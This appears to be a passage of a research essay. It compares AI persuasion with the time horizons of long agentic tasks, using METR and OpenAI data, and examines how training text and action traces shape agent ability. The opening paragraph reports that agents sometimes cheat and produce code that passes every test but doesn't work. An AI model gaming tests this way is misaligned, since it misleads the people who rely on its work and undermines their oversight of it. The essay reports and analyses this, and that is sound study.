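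Cheating is a practical problem as well as a measurement problem. METR uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and then several people review them. A company that delegates a week of programming to an agent would need to do something similar, or it might accept code that passes every test but doesn't work. Time horizons don't include the time spent on this review, which reduces the benefit of delegating.

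### Real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers ordinary work that the company's own researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports these two rates.

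The low figure for inference code shows that some of the weak areas are within software. Developers can at least test automatically whether such code runs and how fast, and agents do well on METR's programming tasks. Inference code is likely harder for agents because it has to fit into a large system with its own history. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and it notes that most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with the existing code.

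Agents also needed more supervision on longer jobs. According to Gear Live (2026), figures that OpenAI published in September showed that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents still did about 3.1 working days of work for every eight hours a person put in. A researcher can get a lot done by checking on several agents in turn, even if few of them could have finished alone.

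Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons are a poor guide to real work, using the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon on real tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI (16 after an adjustment) and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based horizons for comparable models are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

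It may seem impossible for agents to complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks if they are only 80% reliable at 12 or 16 minutes. But METR's formula for the chance of success can produce both results. With a 50% horizon (h) of 2.2 hours and a slope (b) of 0.6,

p(2 hours 50 minutes) = 1 / (1 + (2.83/2.2)^0.6) ≈ 46%

p(13 minutes) = 1 / (1 + (0.22/2.2)^0.6) ≈ 80%

A slope this shallow means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and agents fail fairly often even on short ones. The curve implies that they fail about one in eight five-minute tasks.

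Naam discusses the objection that some of those failures may have been on impossible tasks, for example because the agent lacked access to something it needed. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which could shorten the 80% horizon a great deal. The 50% horizon would change less, because the agent has to complete only 56% of the others to reach 50% overall.

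The benchmark horizons in this comparison are also indirect, because they were converted from ECI rather than measured by METR. ECI is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but other evidence points in the same direction. METR found that agents succeed substantially less often when a person judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

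### Work that needs judgment

METR's November update also included work that a program can't score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The designer of an evaluation has to predict whether it will distinguish strong models from weak ones, whether a model could cheat on it, and whether the results will reflect real use, and may not find out for months.

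METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Faisal likewise writes that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use. But METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to adopt. On this reading, models have improved from poor to passable at designing evaluations, but METR still has to design its own.

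In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task was probably the test, drawn from a collection of rated conceptual arguments, that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. The result is surprising because AI systems changed more minds than champion debaters did in the persuasion experiments. But a model can be good at producing convincing arguments without being good at telling which arguments are sound. Supplying many relevant facts helps persuade someone about a policy, but extra facts may not help a model score a philosophical argument, because it has to notice whether the conclusion follows.

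METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it can't yet calculate a doubling time for them as it does for software. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The shift from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is evidence that models improved within a year, but there is no good way to compare the speed of that improvement with the growth in time horizons.

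METR's evaluations of unreleased models provide examples of poor judgment. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. An agent that makes such mistakes can do every later step correctly and still produce something of little use.

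METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, according to METR (2026). METR was uncertain but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

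There is less evidence about long tasks outside software and research. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were bad at seeing what was on the screen. That comparison predates the 2026 models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

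As of late 2026, agents are weakest at work where they must decide what is worth doing and can't quickly find out whether they were right, such as choosing a research direction or designing an evaluation. They are also still unreliable at projects that last several weeks, some programming in large existing systems, and jobs where a failure rate of one in five is too high.

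## Are models compared with equally skilled people in both cases?

For years, researchers compared models with very different people in studies of persuasion and studies of long tasks. Most persuasion studies recruited members of the public through survey websites, while METR hired professional programmers and security specialists for its long tasks. A model that matches the public at arguing but falls short of professionals at programming may look uneven only because the two groups differ in skill.

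### Persuaders from survey websites

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic had online participants write arguments of about 250 words on 28 policy issues, such as content moderation and rules for space exploration, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument. The human arguments moved readers slightly more than those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic acknowledged that its writers were not experts, and that experts might have been more persuasive than both the writers and the model.

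The comparison may also have understated the model's ability. Its score was an average over four sets of instructions. It would have scored higher with only the best set, though that set let it make up facts.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and coauthors had online participants debate politics with either GPT-4 or a human opponent, instead of receiving single messages. When GPT-4 had personal information about the participant, its odds of increasing their agreement were 81.7% higher than a human opponent's. If human opponents succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed just under 65% of the time. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites the 81.7% figure.

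Schoenegger and colleagues thought weak incentives might have held people back in earlier studies, some of which paid human persuaders nothing extra, or as little as 50 cents per success. They recruited 1,242 Americans for a ten-question quiz. On each question, a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer the quiz taker toward the right answer or the wrong one. Everyone received £5 for about half an hour, and the most persuasive people earned another £10. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice more often than the human persuaders', whether the advice was right or wrong. The £10 prize gave people more reason to try, but the human persuaders were still survey participants rather than professionals.

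*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models directly with people, including the debate and quiz experiments. It measured the difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. The combined value was 0.02 in the models' favor (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, the models' lead would be half a point.

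This average combines very different results. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message rather than a conversation. One study used existing propaganda as its human text. Hölbling and colleagues did not record how skilled or well paid the human persuaders were, so their analysis can't show how much either mattered.

Models have clearly done better since, even against the same kind of opponent. The 132 laypeople in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were also online workers, who received £12 an hour and another £10 if they finished in the top tenth. AI beat them by 8.2 points. Weaker opponents can't explain the move from rough parity to a clear lead, so the cause must be some mix of better models, better instructions and more conversation.

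### The professionals METR timed

According to METR, its testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that about four people typically attempt each task.

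METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would make its human times about 25% longer, which is about the same difference as in this example.

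For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a valid time this way and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that this happens more often with long tasks, which matter most for the latest models.

The testers are skilled but new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. An employee who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon overstates how close an agent is to matching that employee.

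Ignoring failed attempts has the opposite effect. Someone who gives up after five hours shows that the task can take longer than the successful times suggest. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task at which the model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period. This measure compares models and people directly. But a contractor can give up on an unfamiliar problem that an employee would have to solve, so the testers' failure rate is a poor estimate of an employee's, and this horizon probably makes the models look better than they are.

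ErnestScribbler's robustness check showed that these choices change the size of the horizons much more than their growth. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible exception. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks are shorter than a typical tester would need. Recent models' horizons would then also be too short, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

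*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* offers another reason to trust the trend more than the hours. It estimates each model's ability on a scale with no units of time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The models' relative positions therefore depend little on the exact conversion into hours, but a claim such as "this agent can do a day's work" depends on it entirely. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted similar curves to math problems outside METR's tasks and likewise warns that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline.

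### An average and a pass mark

The two fields also score success differently. A persuasion experiment averages everyone's change of opinion, so moving one person by 26 points and another by none counts as a 13-point effect. There is no minimum score that a persuader must reach. An agent usually passes or fails a whole task, so it fails if it does 95% of the work correctly but a mistake in the rest breaks the result.

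AI persuasion looks less impressive when each attempt is graded as a success or a failure. Suppose success means turning an opponent of a policy into a supporter. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of initial opponents supported the policy after talking to AI, just short of the 50% success rate that METR's standard for agents would require on this 14-minute task. The human groups did worse, at 24% to 34%, but a reader who saw only AI's failure rate would be unlikely to call it superhuman.

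Agents could also look better if they were scored relative to people. Such scoring doesn't automatically favor AI, as METR's test with philosophical arguments showed, but it makes a given failure rate easier to interpret.

### Both on one scale

One way to put persuasion and software work on the same scale is to ask how often AI would do better than a randomly chosen skilled person in a single attempt, counting a tie as half a win. If AI succeeds with probability a and the person with probability h, and the two results are independent, AI's score is

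1/2 + (a − h)/2

A score of 50% means that they are equal.

For persuasion, the test is again whether an opponent becomes a supporter. AI's rate is 48%, and the best human group's is 34%.

For software, take a task that typically takes a professional 12 hours, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon, which was about the best that METR had measured in February 2026. The agent passes half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people, so suppose that it finishes within four hours whenever it passes, and that extra time doesn't help it. Suppose too that all the professionals would finish eventually, but that they vary in speed, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.3. If their times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the share who have finished by time T is

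Φ(ln(T/12) / ln 2.3)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. At four hours the share is 9%, and at 36 hours it is 91%.

| Task | AI succeeds | Skilled people succeed | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an opponent into a supporter | 48% | 34% | 57% |
| 12-hour software task, 4-hour deadline | 50% | 9% | 70% |
| 12-hour software task, 12-hour deadline | 50% | 50% | 50% |
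| 12-hour software task, 36-hour deadline | 50% | 91% | 30% |

With a short deadline, AI's advantage over people is larger in software than in persuasion. With a long deadline, AI does worse than professionals in software but better than practiced persuaders at changing minds. The software rows use rough assumptions, but the reversal doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It happens because the agent either succeeds at a software task quickly or not at all, while most people succeed if they have enough time.

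AI's advantage in persuasion looks much larger when results are averaged over many attempts. AI would win only 57% of single attempts, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a new persuader drawn from any of their human groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than AI on average. The figures differ because luck and the listener's temperament decide many single conversations, and averaging removes most of that noise. Averaging would also widen the gap between AI and people on software tasks, in AI's favor with the short deadline and in people's favor with the long one.

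Comparing AI and people at equal cost gives another ranking. At £140 an hour, a canvasser's 14-minute conversation costs about £33. AI produced roughly 1,900 words per conversation, which costs very little, so a campaign could buy a great many AI conversations for the price of one with a canvasser. But AI is only about a quarter to a half cheaper per persuaded voter in the estimate that Simon cites, which includes the cost of reaching voters. The result depends on whether the comparison counts the cost of the conversation alone or of the whole campaign. With agents, it similarly depends on whether the cost includes the time someone spends checking the work.

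### Should AI have to type like a person?

AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to about human speed and message length. Whether that limit is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison.

The limit makes little sense for predicting what will happen when a campaign uses chatbots, because the campaign won't slow them down. Writing quickly is also a real ability, and evaluators don't limit coding agents to human typing speed.

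The limit is more useful for finding out what kind of skill models have, because differences in speed make it harder to tell whether training made them better than experts at choosing what to say. The tie suggests that leading models argue about as well per word as elite debaters, with no clear sign that they argue better. The limit slightly favored AI, which waited 92 seconds before each reply while the coached debaters took 110, and averaged 6.4 turns per conversation to their 4.7.

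Typing may be an unfair handicap for people. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and ordinary speech is several times faster. People could give much more information by speaking, while AI could not talk faster than its listener could follow. AI's lead might well be smaller in spoken conversation, though these experiments cannot show that.

AI's speed counts in its favor in the persuasion experiments but not in time horizons. METR measures how long the person takes and ignores how long the agent takes, so an agent that finishes a 12-hour task in two hours gets no more credit than one that needs ten. This difference makes persuasion look like the stronger skill, even if both fields compare AI with experts.

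### With experts on both sides

The best-known early results compared GPT-4 and its contemporaries with the public at persuasion, where the models were roughly level with ordinary people, and with professionals at software. The gap between the two skills would probably have looked smaller if both comparisons had used the public. Most adults can do some of METR's tasks, such as looking up a fact online, but many of the tasks require programming, which most adults can't do, so GPT-4 would have looked better at software next to the public.

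It is harder to say how the early models would have compared with experts at both persuasion and software. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems could not match professional debaters' rhetoric, but the studies in the meta-analysis did not test language models against such people. A model could match survey participants and still be well below expert level. So the early evidence did not establish that models had reached a professional standard at persuasion but not at software.

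By 2026 there were experts on both sides, and the persuaders had the better preparation. The debaters had 8.9 years of competitive experience on average, chose the topics and did hours of paid research, while METR's testers saw each task for the first time. AI still beat the debaters in conversations of about a quarter of an hour. But agents also do well on software tasks of that length. If success falls off as gradually as it did in OpenAI's own work, with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should pass about 91% of tasks that take a professional 14 minutes:

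1 / (1 + (14/720)^0.6) ≈ 91%

When models are compared with equally skilled people, the remaining gap is mostly between short and long tasks. Leading models match or beat experts at both persuasion and software tasks that take minutes, and they can compete with professionals new to the project on tidy software tasks that take a day or more. They are still unreliable over several weeks, and METR's testers are easier to match than employees who know the project. Persuasion has no equivalent result, because nobody has tested AI against professional campaigners over weeks of finding an audience, earning its trust and changing its mind.

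## What does the training text teach about arguing, and what about acting?

Opinion columns and advertisements reach their audience as text, so a model that learns to write them learns to produce what persuades people. The written record of practical work is usually less complete. A recipe omits the burned batches, and a software update omits the programmer's false starts. According to the explanation from data, pretraining gave models many complete examples of persuasion and very few of someone carrying out a long task.

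Online debates are especially complete records of persuasion. A thread is close to an action trace, because it shows each message a writer sent and the reply they saw before choosing the next one. It usually lacks only the outcome, since few people announce that they have changed their minds.

### What the web is made of

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and format. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the researchers first removed duplicates and obvious junk. They defined 24 formats, had large language models label sample pages, and trained a much smaller model on those labels to classify the whole collection.

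The table groups some of their formats. Developers rarely train on unfiltered web text, so the table also gives the shares that remain after two common filters. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that look educational, and DCLM keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Type of page | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages, ads and spam, user reviews | 15.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
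| Organizations' announcements and self-descriptions | 5.1% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Personal blogs, comment sections, essays and editorials | 37.8% | 34.3% | 49.4% |
| Tutorials, question-and-answer forums, customer support, technical documentation | 5.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |

Persuasive writing makes up about 16% of the unfiltered text if only the first row counts, and 59% if the first three rows all count. The labels can't narrow this range because none of the 24 formats means "argument". Many blog posts are diaries, and a product page may be little more than a list of measurements. Labeling errors probably matter less. The large model was confident of the format on only 79% of pages, but the small model agreed with it on 92% of those.

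Developers of leading commercial models seldom publish their mix of training data, and they add books and code from other sources. So these figures show at most that persuasive writing is plentiful, at somewhere between 5% and 60% of web text, depending on the filter and the definition.

Instructions are less common, at 6% before filtering and about 10% after, and they explain how to do a task rather than record someone doing it. Wettig and colleagues wanted each of their 24 formats to be reasonably common on the web, and none is for records of someone doing a task. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining collections usually contain almost no examples of an agent using tools.

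### Partial records of work

Programming is the best-documented kind of long task, because so many programmers work in public. Even so, each type of record leaves something out:

- Code repositories contain the finished program. Pretraining collections have traditionally split them into single files, which hides how the files depend on each other.
- Commit histories list every saved change in order, but not what the programmer read, ran or tried between saves.
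- Pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared program, often come with a bug report and reviewers' comments. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out that they don't reveal how the programmer found the right files or how test results shaped the final version.
- Bug threads and question-and-answer forums do mention failed attempts, but only the ones that somebody remembered and thought worth typing.
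- Terminal and build logs contain the computer's side of the exchange, including error messages. They rarely explain why someone ran a command or what eventually fixed the error.
- Video tutorials show every click, but as Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, note, the video file has no labels for where the click landed or what the person typed. Presenters can also edit out their mistakes.

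Length is a separate problem because developers usually pretrain on passages of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to save computing power, while a repository or commit history often runs to tens or hundreds of thousands. The model therefore trains on a long project only in fragments, even if the training data contains all of it.

### A bug fix and the work behind it

Suppose that a shop's monthly sales report always leaves out the last day of the month. The published fix might consist of one corrected test and one changed line of code, from

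`for day in range(1, last_day):`

to

`for day in range(1, last_day + 1):`

In Python, the programming language used here, a range stops just before its second number, so the old version ended a day early. The full action trace for this invented example might look like this:

| Action | Result | In the published fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the code for "monthly report" | Matches in nine files | No |
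| Run the report for March | March 31 is missing | No |
| Guess that a time-zone error pushes late sales into April, and change the conversion | March 31 is still missing, and two tests now fail | No |
| Undo the change | The two tests pass again | No |
| Print each day the report covers | The list ends at 30 | No |
| Add 1 to the end of the range | March 31 appears | The changed line |
| Run all the tests | One fails, because its expected total also left out the last day | No |
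| Correct that test and run them all again | Every test passes | The corrected test |

A model trained on a published bug fix can learn what was wrong with the code. But it gets no practice at noticing that a guess has failed, undoing the damage and looking for better evidence, which an agent has to do constantly on a long task.

Essays don't show their drafts either, so a missing process can't be the whole difference. Someone writing about a congestion charge can rely largely on public facts, many of which are already in a model's training text. The programmer had to run the program to learn that the list ended at 30, because nobody had written that down. If someone had pasted the faulty line into a prompt and described the problem, even an early model could probably have corrected it on the first try.

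Real traces are much longer than this one. *daVinci-Dev* collected about 10 million pull requests, which averaged roughly 7,000 tokens each, even with the full original text of the changed files. Its 74,000 recorded traces of an agent working on real programs averaged about 42,000 tokens. Singhal and colleagues used traces of similar length, with around 30 tool calls each.

Recording such a trace requires a working copy of the program and tests that show whether a change succeeded. *daVinci-Dev* estimates that GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has about 300 million pull requests. It cites a public collection of 21,336 tasks that have a working copy and tests, or about one for every 14,000 pull requests.

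Traces of ordinary office work are scarcer still. *CUA-Suite* (2026) describes its 55 hours of recordings as the largest open collection of expert video for desktop computer use. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks because its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the plan (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta paused the program in June after it exposed sensitive data to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). Even a company with Meta's resources thought it had too few action traces, and it had trouble collecting more.

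### Adding traces to the training text

If a lack of traces held agents back, adding some should help. Several teams have tried this in an extra stage, often called midtraining, between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns to predict text, but the text now includes many records of work. The researchers then give the same post-training to this model and to one that skipped midtraining.

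In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model from Alibaba on about 300 billion more tokens. Running real agents to produce that much text would have been too expensive, so they had language models write plans and first steps for research questions without carrying them out. They also added alternative actions at each step of recorded traces, so that the text showed a choice among several options.

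The researchers tested the result on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web research. With three different sets of fine-tuning examples, the score rose from 26.9% to 31.4%, from 28.6% to 39.9%, and from 24.5% to 38.8%. Across several tests, just the first 15 billion tokens produced 3.8 points of an eventual 8-point gain.

However, the added text also drew on Wikipedia and other web pages, and no comparison model received the same amount of ordinary text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra knowledge or from more training.

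Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA tested traces more directly. They trained one copy of a model on 100 billion tokens of mostly software records, such as pull requests, repositories and logs, with action traces making up about a tenth. They trained a second copy on the same kind of text without the traces. They then evaluated both copies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix, using six kinds of scaffolding.

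| Extra training | Standard scaffolding | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 48.1% |
| Software records without traces | 60.5% | 49.9% |
| Software records with traces | 63.5% | 59.8% |

Partial records of work barely helped on their own, and most of the gain came with the traces. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be chance. The ten-point difference in the last column is much less likely to be. The improvement was largest with the scaffolding the original model handled worst, so the traces may mainly have taught the model to cope with unfamiliar tools.

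The benefit was less consistent in a larger model. After 280 billion extra tokens, its success rate on DeepSWE, a set of long, newly written programming tasks, rose from 11.7% to 15.7%. It did not improve on two other programming tests.

These comparisons probably understate how much traces matter, because the models that skipped the extra stage still learned from traces in post-training. In *daVinci-Dev*, a general-purpose base model with 72 billion parameters fixed 38.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on 0.11 billion tokens of traces, and 56.6% after fine-tuning on a different set of 0.7 billion tokens instead. The two sets came from different agents, so quantity may not be the only reason for the improvement. Adding a midtraining stage of 73 billion tokens before the larger set raised the score only to 58.5%.

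The larger set held about 18,500 successful traces, which is tiny next to a pretraining collection. Pretraining must already have supplied much of the knowledge needed to fix these bugs, and a fairly small number of traces was enough to get the model to use it. But the researchers could fill the gap this easily only because somebody else had already built a capable agent whose traces they could use.

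The two teams disagree about the value of partial records. Without fine-tuning, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 47.1% after midtraining on traces alone, and 54.8% when the researchers added pull requests. They conclude that a large and varied supply of pull requests matters most, whereas Singhal and colleagues got little from such records until they added traces. This may be because the two teams began with different models, and a model that knows less about code has more to learn from pull requests.

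Adding traces to ordinary pretraining might not have worked well in any case. A model in pretraining learns to predict every token, and much of a trace is computer output, such as file contents and error messages. When Singhal and colleagues trained a model to predict this output along with the agent's actions, it fixed 27.5% of the bugs, compared with 37.8% for a model that read the output but learned to predict only the actions. Both scores are low because the experiment used an earlier version of the fine-tuning.

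### Learning from screen recordings

Software tutorials on YouTube could supply far more traces than paid workers can record, once a model has inferred the presenter's actions. Lu and colleagues trained a model on recordings with known clicks and keystrokes, then used it to label 39,000 videos, which yielded 1.5 million steps, or about 26 billion tokens. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks, an agent's success rate rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, although part of this gain seems to come from giving it more computation during the test. In a separate test, its accuracy on single steps rose from 64.1% to 69.3%.

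Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video2GUI*, worked on a larger scale. Starting with the titles and descriptions of 500 million videos, they selected about 300,000 hours of good tutorials and extracted 12.7 million traces. Midtraining on about 200 billion tokens of this material raised success on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, from 23.3% to 31.9%, but success on desktop tasks rose only from 10.4% to 12.3%.

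They also trained a version to locate buttons and choose single actions, but not to continue a whole sequence. On tests of single steps, it scored at most about two points lower than the full version. On AndroidWorld it scored 24.1%, losing nearly all the benefit of the videos. This is some of the most direct evidence for the training-data explanation, because the model could evidently learn the separate actions without learning to complete a task. The traces average only about ten steps, so the result may not extend to work that takes days.

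Traces can help an agent even without training. *Watch and Learn* (2025) reports gains of up to 3 percentage points on desktop tasks from putting traces from web videos into the agent's prompt as examples. On a much larger scale, the company Standard Intelligence has collected 11 million hours of screen recordings, which it labels with a model trained on 40,000 hours from paid contractors. Its announcement, *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, gives no scores on standard tests, so it is hard to tell how much the extra scale helped.

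The explanation from data also fits the rapid improvement of agents since 2025. The web still contains few action traces, but developers no longer depend on it for them. Singhal and colleagues list several recent coding models midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and have themselves collected more than a million traces produced by agents. But reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became common in the same period, so we can't tell from the timing alone which contributed more to the improvement.

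### Facts or rhetoric?

These experiments all concern acting. For persuasion, if models persuade mainly by giving people many relevant facts, as the findings on claim density suggest, then pretraining may help mostly by teaching them those facts. The web's many advertisements and opinion pieces may then matter less than their number suggests, and encyclopedia articles could be more useful training text than speeches.

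The training text would still favor persuasion, but for a different reason. A model can put a public fact straight into a message, while an agent often has to find out facts about a particular program or office for itself.

In the conspiracy-theory experiments, a model that had to argue without evidence or reasoning had only about a third of the usual effect. This shows that a fully trained model relies on evidence and reasoning to persuade, but it doesn't show which training pages made it persuasive. It may have learned from editorials how to choose the fact that answers a particular objection.

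To separate the two, researchers could train several models on altered text. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are almost independent across the web, with an overlap of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so researchers could change the mix of formats while leaving the topics roughly the same. They could have a language model rewrite editorials and debates as neutral lists of the same claims. This would be better than deleting them, which would also remove the facts they contain.

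A second model would train on the original writing without the facts about some policy issues. The researchers would pick these issues at random, delete every page about them, and replace those pages with arguments about other subjects. A third model would train on the unaltered text for comparison. All three would then try to persuade people about the chosen issues.

| Training text | Result if facts matter most | Result if rhetoric matters most |
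|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewrites, facts kept | About as persuasive as the unaltered model | Much less persuasive |
| Original writing, facts about the chosen issues removed | Much less persuasive | About as persuasive as the unaltered model |

Both models would need the same post-training, with no persuasive examples in it, or the first model might learn its rhetoric there. The researchers could also give the second model a short briefing on each issue. If the briefing restored its persuasive effect, the model was probably weak because it lacked the facts.

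The number of participants would be manageable. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090 people per model

That is about 3,300 people for the three models, fewer than took part in the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Training the models would be harder. Wettig and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters, each of which took the equivalent of 183 hours on one high-end chip. That is short enough to repeat many times, but a model that small might not persuade anyone, whatever text it was trained on. Researchers would have to pretrain each model from scratch at a size large enough to be persuasive.

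## Does predicting text teach a model how readers will react?

Much of the training text consists of people replying to each other. Knowing what a person believes and wants helps a model predict what they will write back. Pretraining may therefore teach the model something about readers, as well as facts it could present to them. If so, the training task would favor persuasion regardless of how many editorials the web contains.

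### Three bits for a concession

For a passage of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the total pretraining penalty is

L = −[log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, based on all the tokens before it. Base-2 logarithms give the penalty in bits, so halving the probability of the correct token adds one bit.

Suppose a driver writes in an online forum that a charge for entering the city center is unfair because the buses are too slow to replace a car. Someone replies that buses in a similar city became much faster after a charge reduced traffic. The driver's next message might open with a concession, such as "Fair point", or with a new objection.

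A model that relies only on how people usually behave in online arguments might give the concession a 5% chance. But this driver gave a single reason, and the reply answered it. A model that takes this into account might say 40%. If the driver does concede, the higher figure saves

log₂(0.40 / 0.05) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

If the driver raises a new objection instead, however, the model that assigned 40% to a concession has a loss about 0.66 bits higher than the one that assigned 5%. When 40% is the right probability, assigning it lowers the loss by an average of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.66, or about 0.8 bits. A model can therefore lower its loss by distinguishing readers who are likely to concede from those who aren't, and nobody has to label the thread with the driver's beliefs.

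Training rewards learning about readers only weakly, though. If one thread in ten contains such a clear clue, using it saves an average of only 0.08 bits per thread, while encoding all the words in a long thread could easily take a thousand bits or more. A concession also affects the words after it, which adds to the saving. But learning grammar and general knowledge improves prediction far more, so a model would probably learn those first and learn about readers later and less well.

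### From authors to readers

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) made an early, general version of this argument. People's beliefs and goals shape what they write, so the words so far are evidence about the writer, and facts about the writer help predict the next words. A model trained only to predict text may therefore learn to represent some of what a writer believes, wants and intends.

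Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that one author believed, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the articles. A simple classifier, called a probe, could then identify the type of author from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy partway through an article. Setting the network's internal state to the average for one type made it write like that type 89% of the time.

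Networks trained on real text gave similar results. Andreas describes one that learned to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing their star ratings. The activity of a single artificial neuron indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and forcing that activity up or down changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In another study, probes recovered the state of objects described in a text, such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97% accuracy.

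These probes looked for properties of writers and of the things they described, not of readers. The same argument applies to readers only when they write back. In a forum thread, the person who reads one message writes the next, so a model that infers how that person took the message predicts the reply better. A model can also learn from an editorial, whose author may have anticipated objections, but the text doesn't show whether it convinced anyone. A chatbot's user is also a writer, so a model might represent the user's traits in the same way, but the studies that Andreas reviews didn't test this.

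Some text does record whether an argument worked. On ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers ran their covert accounts, members acknowledge when a discussion has changed their view. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) compared similar counterarguments to the same opinion. They found that the relation between the language of the original post and that of the reply was highly predictive of whether the reply changed the poster's view. So a model can better predict whether a reply will succeed if it considers the person being answered as well as whether the reply is well written.

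Researchers still use data from ChangeMyView. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) examines whether a writer's strategies help identify which arguments succeed. But ChangeMyView is a tiny part of the web, and its members are unusually open to changing their minds, so it can't have taught models much about stubborn readers.

### A listener who ignores rhetoric

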